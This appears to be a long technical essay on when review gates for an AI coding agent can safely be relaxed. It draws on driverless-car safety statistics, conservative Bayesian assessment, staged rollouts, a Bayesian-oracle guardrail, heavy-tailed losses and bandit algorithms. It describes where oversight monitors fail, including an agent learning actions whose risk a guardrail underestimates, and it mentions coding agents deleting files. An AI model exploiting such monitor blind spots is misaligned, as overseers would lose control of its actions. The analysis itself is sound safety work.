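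A clean record means little without the number of failures one would have expected, as Waymo's city figures show. The company reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta or Los Angeles, a 100% reduction in both compared with human drivers. Over the 8.6 million miles it had driven in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time. Over its 67 million miles in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and the chance of an equally dangerous fleet having none is roughly 1 in 20,000.

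Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one. In figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash. (Kalra and Paddock counted deaths nationwide, so their rate is different.) Waymo had no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in Teoh's study, but human drivers would have had only about one. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

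Over 271 million miles, the same rate implies about six fatal crashes. Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes in that category were fatal. If all three were, the 95% upper bound on its fatal-crash rate would be about 1.3 times the human rate. Waymo's record makes it unlikely that its cars are much deadlier than human drivers, but doesn't by itself prove that they are less deadly. The comparison is rough because Waymo drives more on slow streets, where we would expect any driver to cause fewer deaths. Waymo has other evidence, including simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash in which it took the place of the driver who initiated it.

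The record also includes deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled into a parking lot, fell in front of another car and later died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Neither crash looks like the Waymo's fault, but the statistics for both human drivers and Waymos count crashes regardless of fault. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million.

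### What a large fleet adds

One car driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 1,250 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo did it much sooner because many cars use the same driving software and each car's miles count as evidence about all of them. Evidence about AI agents can be pooled on an even larger scale. A vendor that supplies the same agent to 1,000 companies like the one in the example would see a billion actions a year. In 11 days, it would see the 30 million actions that one company would need 30 years to collect.

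Pooling also spreads the cost of learning the catastrophe rate across companies. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the first catastrophe comes after about 100,000 actions on average, which takes the whole fleet less than an hour. One company loses $10 million, and the other 999 can learn from its accident. The identity still holds for the fleet, but each company's expected loss from the first catastrophe is $10,000.

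This works only if someone recognizes the catastrophe, reports it and stops the other agents quickly. Each day of delay would mean about 27 more catastrophes. The counts for Waymo come from crash reports that US regulators require from companies that operate driverless cars. The public learned about the file deletions by OpenAI's coding agent partly because a well-known user posted about his.

Pooled actions are also less informative when they resemble one another. The rule of three assumes each action is an independent test, but a thousand routine tasks repeated a thousand times each are closer to a thousand tests than a million. Shared software can make a whole fleet fail together. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving cars stopped across the city and on freeways, and several crashes seem to have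 followed. Millions of uneventful miles by separate cars would have given little warning of a failure that stopped them all at once.

An average can also hide differences between places. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure may be mostly chance because Waymo had driven few miles there. A designer who looks only at the pooled figure would not notice if one setting really were worse, and a rare catastrophe would happen too few times to check each setting separately.

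### When the model or the setting changes

By the time an agent had accumulated thirty years of uneventful actions, it would have been changed or replaced, so the record would be evidence about an earlier agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs or two environments are. Without such a measure, nobody can calculate how much the old record shows about a new agent or a new environment.

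In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not qualified for freeway driving. The car stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but a fifth swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping is often the cautious choice on a city street, but Waymo's long record on such streets was poor evidence about what would happen when a car stopped on a freeway.

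A software update can cause the same problem even when the place stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each one. It says that its mileage measures the overall effect of its service, and it relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is safe. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Engineers therefore need a long run without failures after the fix before they can trust the program even as much as they did before.

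They also consider a developer whose products have all met the standard so far. If an observer starts with no idea how often this developer succeeds, then after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five safe releases, the estimated chance that the sixth is unsafe is 1 in 7. Similar methods and small changes between releases may justify more optimism, but newer models are not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than its predecessor at leaving protected data alone.

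If the company's vendor replaces the model every three months, no version completes more than 250,000 actions. Even if none of them causes a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 83,000, which is too high to rule out the true rate of 1 in 100,000. An agent that dangerous would get through a quarter without a catastrophe about 8% of the time.

The company might reply that most updates change very little. Suppose it somehow knows that the old model's rate was 1 in 20 million, half the break-even rate, and is 99% sure that the new model is just as safe. In the remaining 1% of cases, the update has raised the rate to 1 in 100,000. The expected rate is then

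0.99 × (1 / 20,000,000) + 0.01 × (1 / 100,000) ≈ 1.5 in 10 million,

which is above the break-even rate. A 1% doubt about whether the old evidence still applies is enough to make reviewing every action worthwhile again.

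## Can prior knowledge or a staged rollout make up for missing failures?

The calculation about the updated model combined a record with a belief, the 99% confidence that the update had changed nothing. Bayesian updating always combines the two, which is not unsafe in itself. If a designer's prior gives dangerous rates the right weight, then after every action the company can compare the expected loss with the cost of a review, and relax the gate at the right time. But until something fails, the record does little to correct a bad prior.

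### With no failures, the prior decides

Suppose the designer starts from a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and then sees *n* clean actions. An action counts as clean if it went ahead without a catastrophe, or if a perfect reviewer examined it and found nothing catastrophic. With no failures to add, the Beta formula from the software installation example reduces to

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the estimated failure rate after 10,000 clean actions is 1/10,002. The numerator stays at 1 unless there is a failure, so the estimate falls only as more clean actions are recorded. The company's break-even rate is 1 in 10 million, which means the gate stays strict until the record reaches about ten million actions, and that takes ten years.

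| Prior | Estimate before any evidence | Estimate after 10,000 clean actions | Clean actions before the gate relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 million |
| Beta(1, 99,999), centered on the true rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 9.9 million |
| Beta(1, 99,999,999), confident | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | none |

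The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways to represent having no prior knowledge, yet they differ by five years in how much work is needed before the gate can be relaxed. A designer who starts with a confident prior relaxes the gate on the first day, and 10,000 clean actions barely change the estimate.

Catastrophes don't correct this prior quickly either, because it has the weight of 100 million observations. At the true rate of 1 in 100,000, the gate would tighten only after the tenth catastrophe, about a year and $100 million later. A Beta(0.001, 99,999.999) prior starts from the same estimate of 1 in 100 million but has a thousandth of the weight, so the gate would tighten after the first catastrophe. Both priors relax the gate immediately, and the designer can't tell from any number of clean actions which was the wiser choice.

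*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against choosing a prior for mathematical convenience. A complete prior distribution contains far more detail than anyone knows. The invented detail hardly matters when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but it can determine the conclusion when there are few or none.

As with the updated model, a small doubt can dominate the estimate. In an example from Strigini (2025), someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 1 in 10 million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, has an expected risk of about 1 in 1,000. A designer who is 90% sure that the agent's rate is 1 in 100 million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, has an expected rate about ten times the break-even rate.

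Clean actions gradually reduce this doubt. The expected rate falls below break-even after about 250,000 of them, or about 440,000 if the dangerous possibility is instead a rate of 1 in 420,000. Doubt lasts longest about intermediate rates, because a very high rate would soon cause a failure and a very low one would do little damage. The designer seldom has any evidence about exactly which rate to treat as the dangerous possibility.

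### Stating only what can be defended

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this problem by requiring only a partial prior. The approach goes back to work such as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, which starts from the premise that a safety claim is rarely certain. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

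Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Let *X* be the unknown probability of a fatality per mile. The assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering target ε:

Pr(*X* ≤ ε) = θ.

The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after *n* miles without a death, that *X* is no higher than some less demanding limit *p*. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. The share θ sits at ε, the highest rate that still meets the target. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above *p*, because a car that narrowly fails the requirement is the hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence is then at least

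θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

Their example sets *p* at the human death rate, as Kalra and Paddock did, and the target ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the target, the conservative method requires 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

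In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the earlier work, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that a death changes the comparison. In one of their cases, restoring 95% confidence after a single death takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even when the conservative method starts from 90% prior confidence. After a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a good car would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car isn't good.

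The company's break-even rule uses an expected rate rather than a confidence level, so it has a different worst prior. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. For the expected rate, they cite an earlier theorem in which the doubtful share sits at whatever rate does the most harm given the length of the record. Applying that theorem to the company, with a target of 1 in 100 million, gives the following results.

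| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million | Clean actions before the gate relaxes | Chance that an agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 million | almost zero |
| 50% | 3.1 million | almost zero |
| 90% | 440,000 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 41,000 | 66% |

Well-founded confidence of 90% therefore shortens a ten-year test to about five months, and a dangerous agent would rarely pass it. This is the best case for prior knowledge. But a designer who says 99% when the evidence supports only 90% gets a test that the company's actual agent passes two times out of three.

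So the company needs good evidence for its 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The assessor should then ask how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have no dangerous faults. Even expensive verification has failed badly. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment before operation was wrong.

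### Expanding a little at a time

A company without much confidence could still start small and expand as long as nothing goes wrong. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, recommend a version of this for driverless cars. The developer first gathers enough evidence to expect that the car is safe enough, then uses data from the road to become more confident.

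The mathematics is simplest for a system that might have no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, call the probability of this *p*<sub>nf</sub>. If the system does have a fault, it fails on each use with probability *q*. Its chance of surviving *n* uses is

*p*<sub>nf</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>nf</sub>)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

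Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Someone who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore expect at least a 99% chance of no failure over any number of uses.

Regulators also want protection in case the software does have a fault, which requires evidence that *q* is low. A new type of aircraft may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, while the whole fleet may eventually make 100 million to a billion flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that the test flights need to justify only the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues offer this to explain how certification already works in practice, and propose experiments to check the numbers.

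In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They again use the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated confidence. An assessor who is 92% sure that a system is fault-free can have 95% confidence that it will operate without a mishap for about five times as long as it already has. They call this period the confidence horizon. After 10,000 actions without a mishap, the horizon is the next 50,000, and if those are also free of mishaps, it is the next 300,000.

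For the company, 95% confidence is too low at the start. Skipping review for the next 50,000 actions saves $50,000, but a 5% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $500,000. The step is worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5%, so the company would have to be about 99.1% sure beforehand that its agent can never cause one. The same 5% risk would be acceptable for a step of 500,000 actions, but the company would need 100,000 clean actions to justify a step that large.

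Growth also uses up the horizon faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years, which supports ten more years at the same scale. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon is about 15 months. Software can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose a vendor's agent works for a year at ten companies like the one in the example. Its ten million clean actions would support another 50 million, which would last those ten companies five years but would last only 18 days if the vendor had 1,000 companies.

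The method suits systems that do a narrow job in a controlled place and rarely change. Bishop and colleagues mention an autonomous crane in a factory, whose safety monitor might be simple enough to have a good chance of being faultless. They don't expect substantial confidence of this sort for self-driving cars on public roads, which meet complicated situations and receive frequent updates. A coding agent with access to a company's servers is more like the car than the crane.

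In a weaker version of the argument, the assessor only needs to be confident that the failure rate is below some tiny limit, not that it is zero. The formula then stays nearly correct for as long as failures at that rate would add little risk. If the limit is 1 in 100 million, a year of the company's actions would add at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

In either version, when the step is large, the final confidence comes mostly from the prior confidence. To be 95% confident over a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must be almost 95% confident before seeing any record. A single mishap ends the process because it proves that the system was not fault-free. The company's actual agent, which causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 100,000 actions on average, has a 90% chance of getting through the first 10,000 actions without one. If it does, it has a 39% chance of causing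 a catastrophe in the next 50,000. The promised 5% risk is an average over all the agents the assessor considers possible, most of which are assumed to be faultless.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Each expansion relies on the system staying the same, but software updates change it, and Koopman and Wagner note that repeating full-scale road tests for every update would probably be unaffordable. Developers would therefore like to reuse the old version's record. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

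If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict target, but has only an indirect reason to trust the new one.

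Beyond a certain point, a longer failure-free record for the old version makes the new version look worse. The assessor's worst prior includes a small chance that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. Each failure-free mile by the old version makes this possibility more plausible, but gives no evidence of how the new version drives.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), considered a milder change, in which the same car drives in the same city in summer instead of winter. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios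 raises this to about 89.9%, as would 120 more summer scenarios. A winter scenario is thus worth about an eighth of a summer one, even though the car's software has not changed and summer conditions are probably easier. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence.

The detail of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. As long as it never fails, an assessor who can't tell the two types of failure apart loses nothing, but after one failure the distinction matters. In one case, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. An assessor who knows only that it made a mistake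 concludes that about ten billion more correct decisions would restore confidence, while one who knows which type of mistake it was needs about ten trillion.

A single mistake of this type can be strong evidence that a monitor is bad, because a good monitor might almost never make one, even if it makes other mistakes. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make this type of mistake, no number of correct decisions restores confidence after one. A gate's log has the same weakness if it counts denials without recording the reasons.

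Salako and Muhammad also test what happens when the assessor doubts that each decision is an independent trial. As the failure-free record grows, confidence rises at first but eventually falls back toward zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a sign that the system has been in an easy stretch. In an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), they stress that a result is conservative only relative to the statistical model behind it.

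### Acting on the worst plausible theory

The methods so far estimate one failure rate for a whole system, but a gate has to assess individual actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) extends the conservative idea to that task. Its guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It updates each theory's weight as evidence arrives.

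The guardrail keeps a set of plausible theories and acts on the one that predicts the most harm. The company's break-even rule instead averages the theories' predictions according to their weights. Bengio and colleagues compare averaging to a committee on which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the average can hide a correct warning.

The guardrail builds the set by ranking the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and every theory ranked above it. Suppose the true theory had prior weight *w*, and the designer accepts a probability δ that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is never higher than the guardrail's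 estimate. The result holds even when each observation depends on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions change what it sees next.

Suppose the company considers two theories equally likely: that its agent causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions, or once in 100 million. If it accepts a 5% chance of failure, α has to be just under 2.5%. The guardrail then treats the agent as dangerous until the weight of the first theory falls below α, which takes about 370,000 clean actions. An agent with the higher catastrophe rate would complete that many without a catastrophe only about 2.6% of the time.

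Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit that can explode. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features add to the reward. The agent learns about the rule from its rewards, but a reward above a threshold blows up the bandit and ends the game. High-reward options are therefore also dangerous, as an action that increases profits might be. The guardrail forbids any option whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit.

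Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail kept few theories, rarely rejected anything and often let the agent blow itself up. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. A guardrail given the true rule had almost no explosions under a strict risk limit but many under a 10% limit, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

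The experiment therefore doesn't show an advantage over averaging, but it may not be a fair test of the idea. The hidden rule was always among the theories and started with exactly the right weight, so the average was already well calibrated. Extra caution should help most when the weights are wrong.

The guardrail can't help if none of its theories is true. Suppose the company's agent has a true failure rate of 1 in a million actions, which neither of the guardrail's two theories allows. Such an agent has a 69% chance of completing 370,000 clean actions. The guardrail would then drop the more dangerous theory and estimate the risk at 1 in 100 million, a hundred times too low. A designer can add more theories, but each then starts with less weight, which requires a smaller α and more caution.

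Computation is another obstacle. A full theory of what an agent's commands might do to a company's servers is far too large to write down, let alone compare with thousands of others before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights and to search for cautious theories. They acknowledge that the network would make errors, and that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

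The guardrail can also be too cautious to be useful. Some simple theories fit any amount of evidence and still predict that a harmless action will be harmful, and Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how much such theories would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help. How serious the problem is depends on what happens to a rejected action. If the gate sends it to a reviewer, at worst the company keeps reviewing everything, which still costs far less than the catastrophes would. If the gate blocks it, the agent may do almost no work, and its users may switch the guardrail off.

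## What do heavy-tailed losses do to averages and to bandit algorithms?

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail acts on the most worrying theory it cannot rule out. Most bandit algorithms start instead from each option's average result, which is usually misleading when catastrophes are rare.

### The average before the first catastrophe

Suppose the company lets a bandit algorithm choose among three ways to handle an action: review it, allow it, or copy the affected data to a place the agent can't reach and then allow it. The company scores each option by how much money it saves compared with a review. Allowing the action saves $1, but one action in 100,000 causes $10 million in damage. Copying the data first costs 30 cents and makes any damage cheap to repair.

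| Option | Average result until the first catastrophe | True expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | +$1.00 | −$99.00 |
| Copy the data, then allow | +$0.70 | +$0.70 |
| Review | $0 | $0 |

Until the first catastrophe, the average for allowing is exactly +$1, so a learner that picks the highest average picks the worst option. The results don't vary at all, so the learner can't tell from them that the average is unreliable. About 90% of records of 10,000 unreviewed actions contain no catastrophe. If a catastrophe comes on the 10,000th action, the average falls to −$999, and if it comes on the 300,000th, to about −$32. Either average ranks allowing last, but by then the company has already lost $10 million.

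UCB1's bonus for uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the company would have to rescale its results to make one unit worth $10 million. If the only choices are allowing and reviewing, then after 10,000 trials of each (*t* = 20,000 and *N* = 10,000), the bonus √(3 ln *t* / (2*N*)) is about 0.0385, or about $385,000. A difference of $99 is tiny by comparison, so the algorithm keeps choosing whichever option it has tried less and allows about half of all actions. The bonus would shrink to $99 only after hundreds of billions of trials.

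### When losses vary in size

Real losses range from a few cents to the value of the whole business. A loss is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are likely enough to make up much of the average, or to make the average infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which a loss *X* exceeds *x* with probability

Pr(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is *am* / (*a* − 1).

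Suppose every unreviewed action causes a Pareto loss of at least 10 cents, with *a* = 1.1. The average loss is then $1.10, so a $1 review that prevents it is just worthwhile. To see what a record of *n* actions would show, take the loss that an action exceeds with probability 1/*n*, which is *mn*<sup>1/*a*</sup>. This is roughly the largest loss in a typical record. The share of the average that comes from losses above any size *K* is (*K*/*m*)<sup>−(*a* − 1)</sup>, so the share beyond the typical largest loss is

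*n*<sup>−(*a* − 1)/*a*</sup>.

In a record of 10,000 actions, the largest loss is typically $433. Losses larger than that account for 43% of the true average of $1.10, and the rest contribute only 62 cents. In about nine records out of ten, the average loss is below $1, so the company wrongly stops reviewing.

| Tail exponent | Share of the average beyond the largest loss typical of 10,000 draws | The same for 1 million draws |
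|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 16% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 43% | 28% |

The largest loss varies from one record to another. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, adjusts for this by multiplying the share by Γ(2 − 1/*a*), where Γ is the gamma function, which lowers the 43% to 41%. He also notes that the sample average is unbiased, because a few records contain losses large enough to offset the low averages in the others. Most records still understate the average loss. In his simulations of a Pareto variable with an exponent of 1.25, the average of 1,000 draws was below the true average about 80% of the time. With a normal distribution, the hidden part after 1,000 draws is only about 0.3% of a standard deviation.

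When losses are heavy-tailed, their average stabilizes slowly as data accumulates. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates that a Pareto variable with an exponent of 3 needs 543 observations for its average to become as stable as a normal variable's average is after 30. With an exponent of about 1.14, it needs over a billion more observations than the normal variable.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Any actual record still has a finite average, but it tends to keep rising as the record grows and includes larger losses. In practice, a company's losses have some limit, and that limit largely determines the expected loss. With an exponent of 0.8 and a minimum loss of 10 cents, the expected loss is about $19 if no loss can exceed $10 million and about $50 if the limit is $1 billion. Losses no larger than the largest one typically seen in 10,000 actions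 contribute only $3.60 in either case. The designer would need to know both the exponent and the limit, and the evidence for both comes from the few largest losses.

### Bandits for extreme payoffs

Researchers have designed bandit algorithms for payoffs like these. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, assume only that each reward *X* has a limited moment, meaning that

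E|*X*|<sup>1+ε</sup> ≤ *u*

for some ε between 0 and 1 and some known number *u*. With ε = 1, this just says that the variance is finite and the designer knows a bound on the average squared reward. Bubeck and colleagues replace the ordinary average with a more robust estimate, and prove that regret then grows only in proportion to

(*u* / Δ)<sup>1/ε</sup> log *T*,

where Δ is the gap between an option's expected reward and the best one's, and *T* is the number of turns. Regret is thus still logarithmic, and they show that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

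One of their estimates, the median of means, divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A single extreme result distorts only one block's average, so it barely moves the median. For 95% confidence their formula uses 24 blocks, so catastrophes have little effect on the estimate until about half the blocks contain one. At the company's true rate, that takes around 1.7 million unreviewed actions. Another version, the truncated mean, leaves out results beyond a cutoff that rises as evidence accumulates. With the correct *u* for the company, the cutoff at the 10,000th trial is around $700,000, so the estimate would leave out a $10 million catastrophe. The algorithm compensates by treating the estimate as very uncertain, but an upper-confidence-bound algorithm tries an option more when its estimate is uncertain.

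The guaranteed bound is also large, even though it grows only logarithmically. For a loss *L* with probability *p*, the average squared loss is *pL*² and the gap is about *pL*, so *u*/Δ is about *L*, the cost of one catastrophe. The bound for the truncated mean is roughly 32*L* times the logarithm of the number of actions. For a million actions, the bound is about $4.5 billion, whereas allowing everything for a year would lose about $99 million.

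To set *u*, the company needs an upper limit on *pL*², so it must already have a limit on the catastrophe rate. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *$(\epsilon, u)$-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, prove that an algorithm that isn't given *u* cannot always match the guarantee that is possible when *u* is known. They construct pairs of problems with different values of *u*. Any algorithm does badly on at least one problem in the pair, and the shortfall grows without limit as the two values move apart.

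Genalti and Metelli (2026) show in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that when the variance is finite but the designer knows no bound on it, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, compared with the square root of *T* for bounded rewards. Over a million turns, that makes regret ten times larger, ignoring constants. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per turn shrinks toward zero uniformly over every ε above 0.

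However, these impossibility results concern rare, large gains that a learner may never see because it gave up on the best option after a run of small rewards. Genalti and colleagues show that the difficulty largely disappears if the best option's extreme results are losses rather than gains. The company can meet that condition by scoring a review as −$1, an uneventful action as $0 and a catastrophe as −$10 million. Reviewing is then the best option, and it has no rare, large gains for the learner to miss.

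But Genalti and colleagues' algorithm needs a minimum number of nonzero results from each option before it can rate that option. Under this scoring, an unreviewed action produces a nonzero result only when it is catastrophic. The algorithm would therefore keep allowing actions until around 400 catastrophes had occurred, which would take about 40 years. Genalti and colleagues have in mind continuously varying rewards, which are practically never zero, and a few cents of ordinary variation in the company's costs would remove the problem. The regret guarantee would still be a multiple of the cost of a catastrophe.

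*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives a more general condition under which a learner doesn't need the moment bound. A rare event with probability *p* has often not happened after about 1/*p* trials, when the standard error of the average is about √(*p* × visible variance). The condition is that the event contributes at most a fixed multiple of that standard error to the best option's mean. The spread of the results so far then gives some warning of how much of the mean is missing. Pareto rewards can satisfy this condition.

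This condition applies only to hidden gains, because the algorithm has to avoid underrating the best option. A cautious gate would need the same condition for hidden losses, because it has to avoid overrating a dangerous option. The company's agent fails that condition for any multiple, since the hidden loss is about $100 an action and the visible variance is zero.

### Averaging only the worst cases

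A company might also care more about one $10 million loss than about 100,000 losses of $100. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects this by averaging only a chosen fraction of the worst results. At the 99.9% level, that fraction is the worst thousandth. An action that always loses $100 has a CVaR of $100. An action that loses $10 million once in 100,000 times has the same expected loss, but its CVaR is $100,000 because the $10 million losses make up 1% of the worst thousandth.

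CVaR would therefore make the company much more cautious if the company knew the distribution, but estimating CVaR takes a lot of data. A record of 10,000 actions has only ten results in the worst thousandth, and if none of them is a catastrophe, the estimated CVaR of allowing an action is a gain of $1. A record of 100,000 actions has 100 results in the tail, but 37% of such records would contain no catastrophe. An estimate within 20% of the true figure would again require about 96 catastrophes, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for driverless cars.

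Simulation makes tail outcomes easier to collect. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) trains financial hedging policies at the 99.9% level, where only a small fraction of the simulated losses determines the objective. Policies trained with a statistical model of the tail had smaller errors in extreme scenarios than those trained on the raw simulated losses, and the two did about equally well in ordinary conditions. The method is useful if the simulator produces realistic catastrophes. For a coding agent, the simulator's designers would have to anticipate how the agent might destroy something.

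*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) instead runs more tests on the parts of a process that contribute most to uncertainty about the worst cases. On simple benchmarks, this took a quarter to half as many queries as testing complete runs. But the method uses a short pilot to choose those parts, so if the pilot misses a rare severe outcome, the method will test the part that produces it too little. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) reports that extreme losses can also make CVaR estimates unstable, and recommends truncating those losses. The truncation error stays under control only if the losses have a finite moment of the right kind, so the designer again needs to know something about losses that haven't happened yet.

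### When the learner is unlucky

The regret guarantees so far describe expected regret, which is an average over everything that could happen to the learner. Lai and Robbins found the lowest rate at which it can grow for an algorithm that also has to perform well on other problems of the same type. Such an algorithm must try a worse option about

log *T* / *D*

times, where *D* measures how much evidence each trial gives, on average, that the option really is worse. For the company, *D* depends on how easily one can tell a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 from the break-even rate of 1 in 10 million. It is about 0.000036 per action. In the first million actions, the formula gives about 380,000 without review, with nearly four catastrophes and a regret of $38 million. Reviewing everything would cost $1 million. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long runs, so these figures are rough,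 but they show how expensive even an ideal bandit's exploration can be.

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that algorithms tuned to reach this minimum carry another risk. For many common types of reward, including normally distributed ones, the probability that regret exceeds *x* is roughly

Pr(regret > *x*) ≈ 1 / *x*

over a wide range of *x*. A regret ten times as large is thus only about ten times less likely. The approximation gives the rate of decline and ignores constant factors.

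Large regret usually starts when the best option is unlucky in its first few trials. Suppose the medium setting of a gate is best but does badly at first. The algorithm then tries it only about log *T* more times, which may be too few to correct the mistake. The probability of getting only unlucky results falls exponentially with the number of trials, so over log *T* trials it falls only as a power of *T*. Overrating a worse option for the whole run would require unusually good results on nearly every turn, which is far less likely when the rewards are well behaved.

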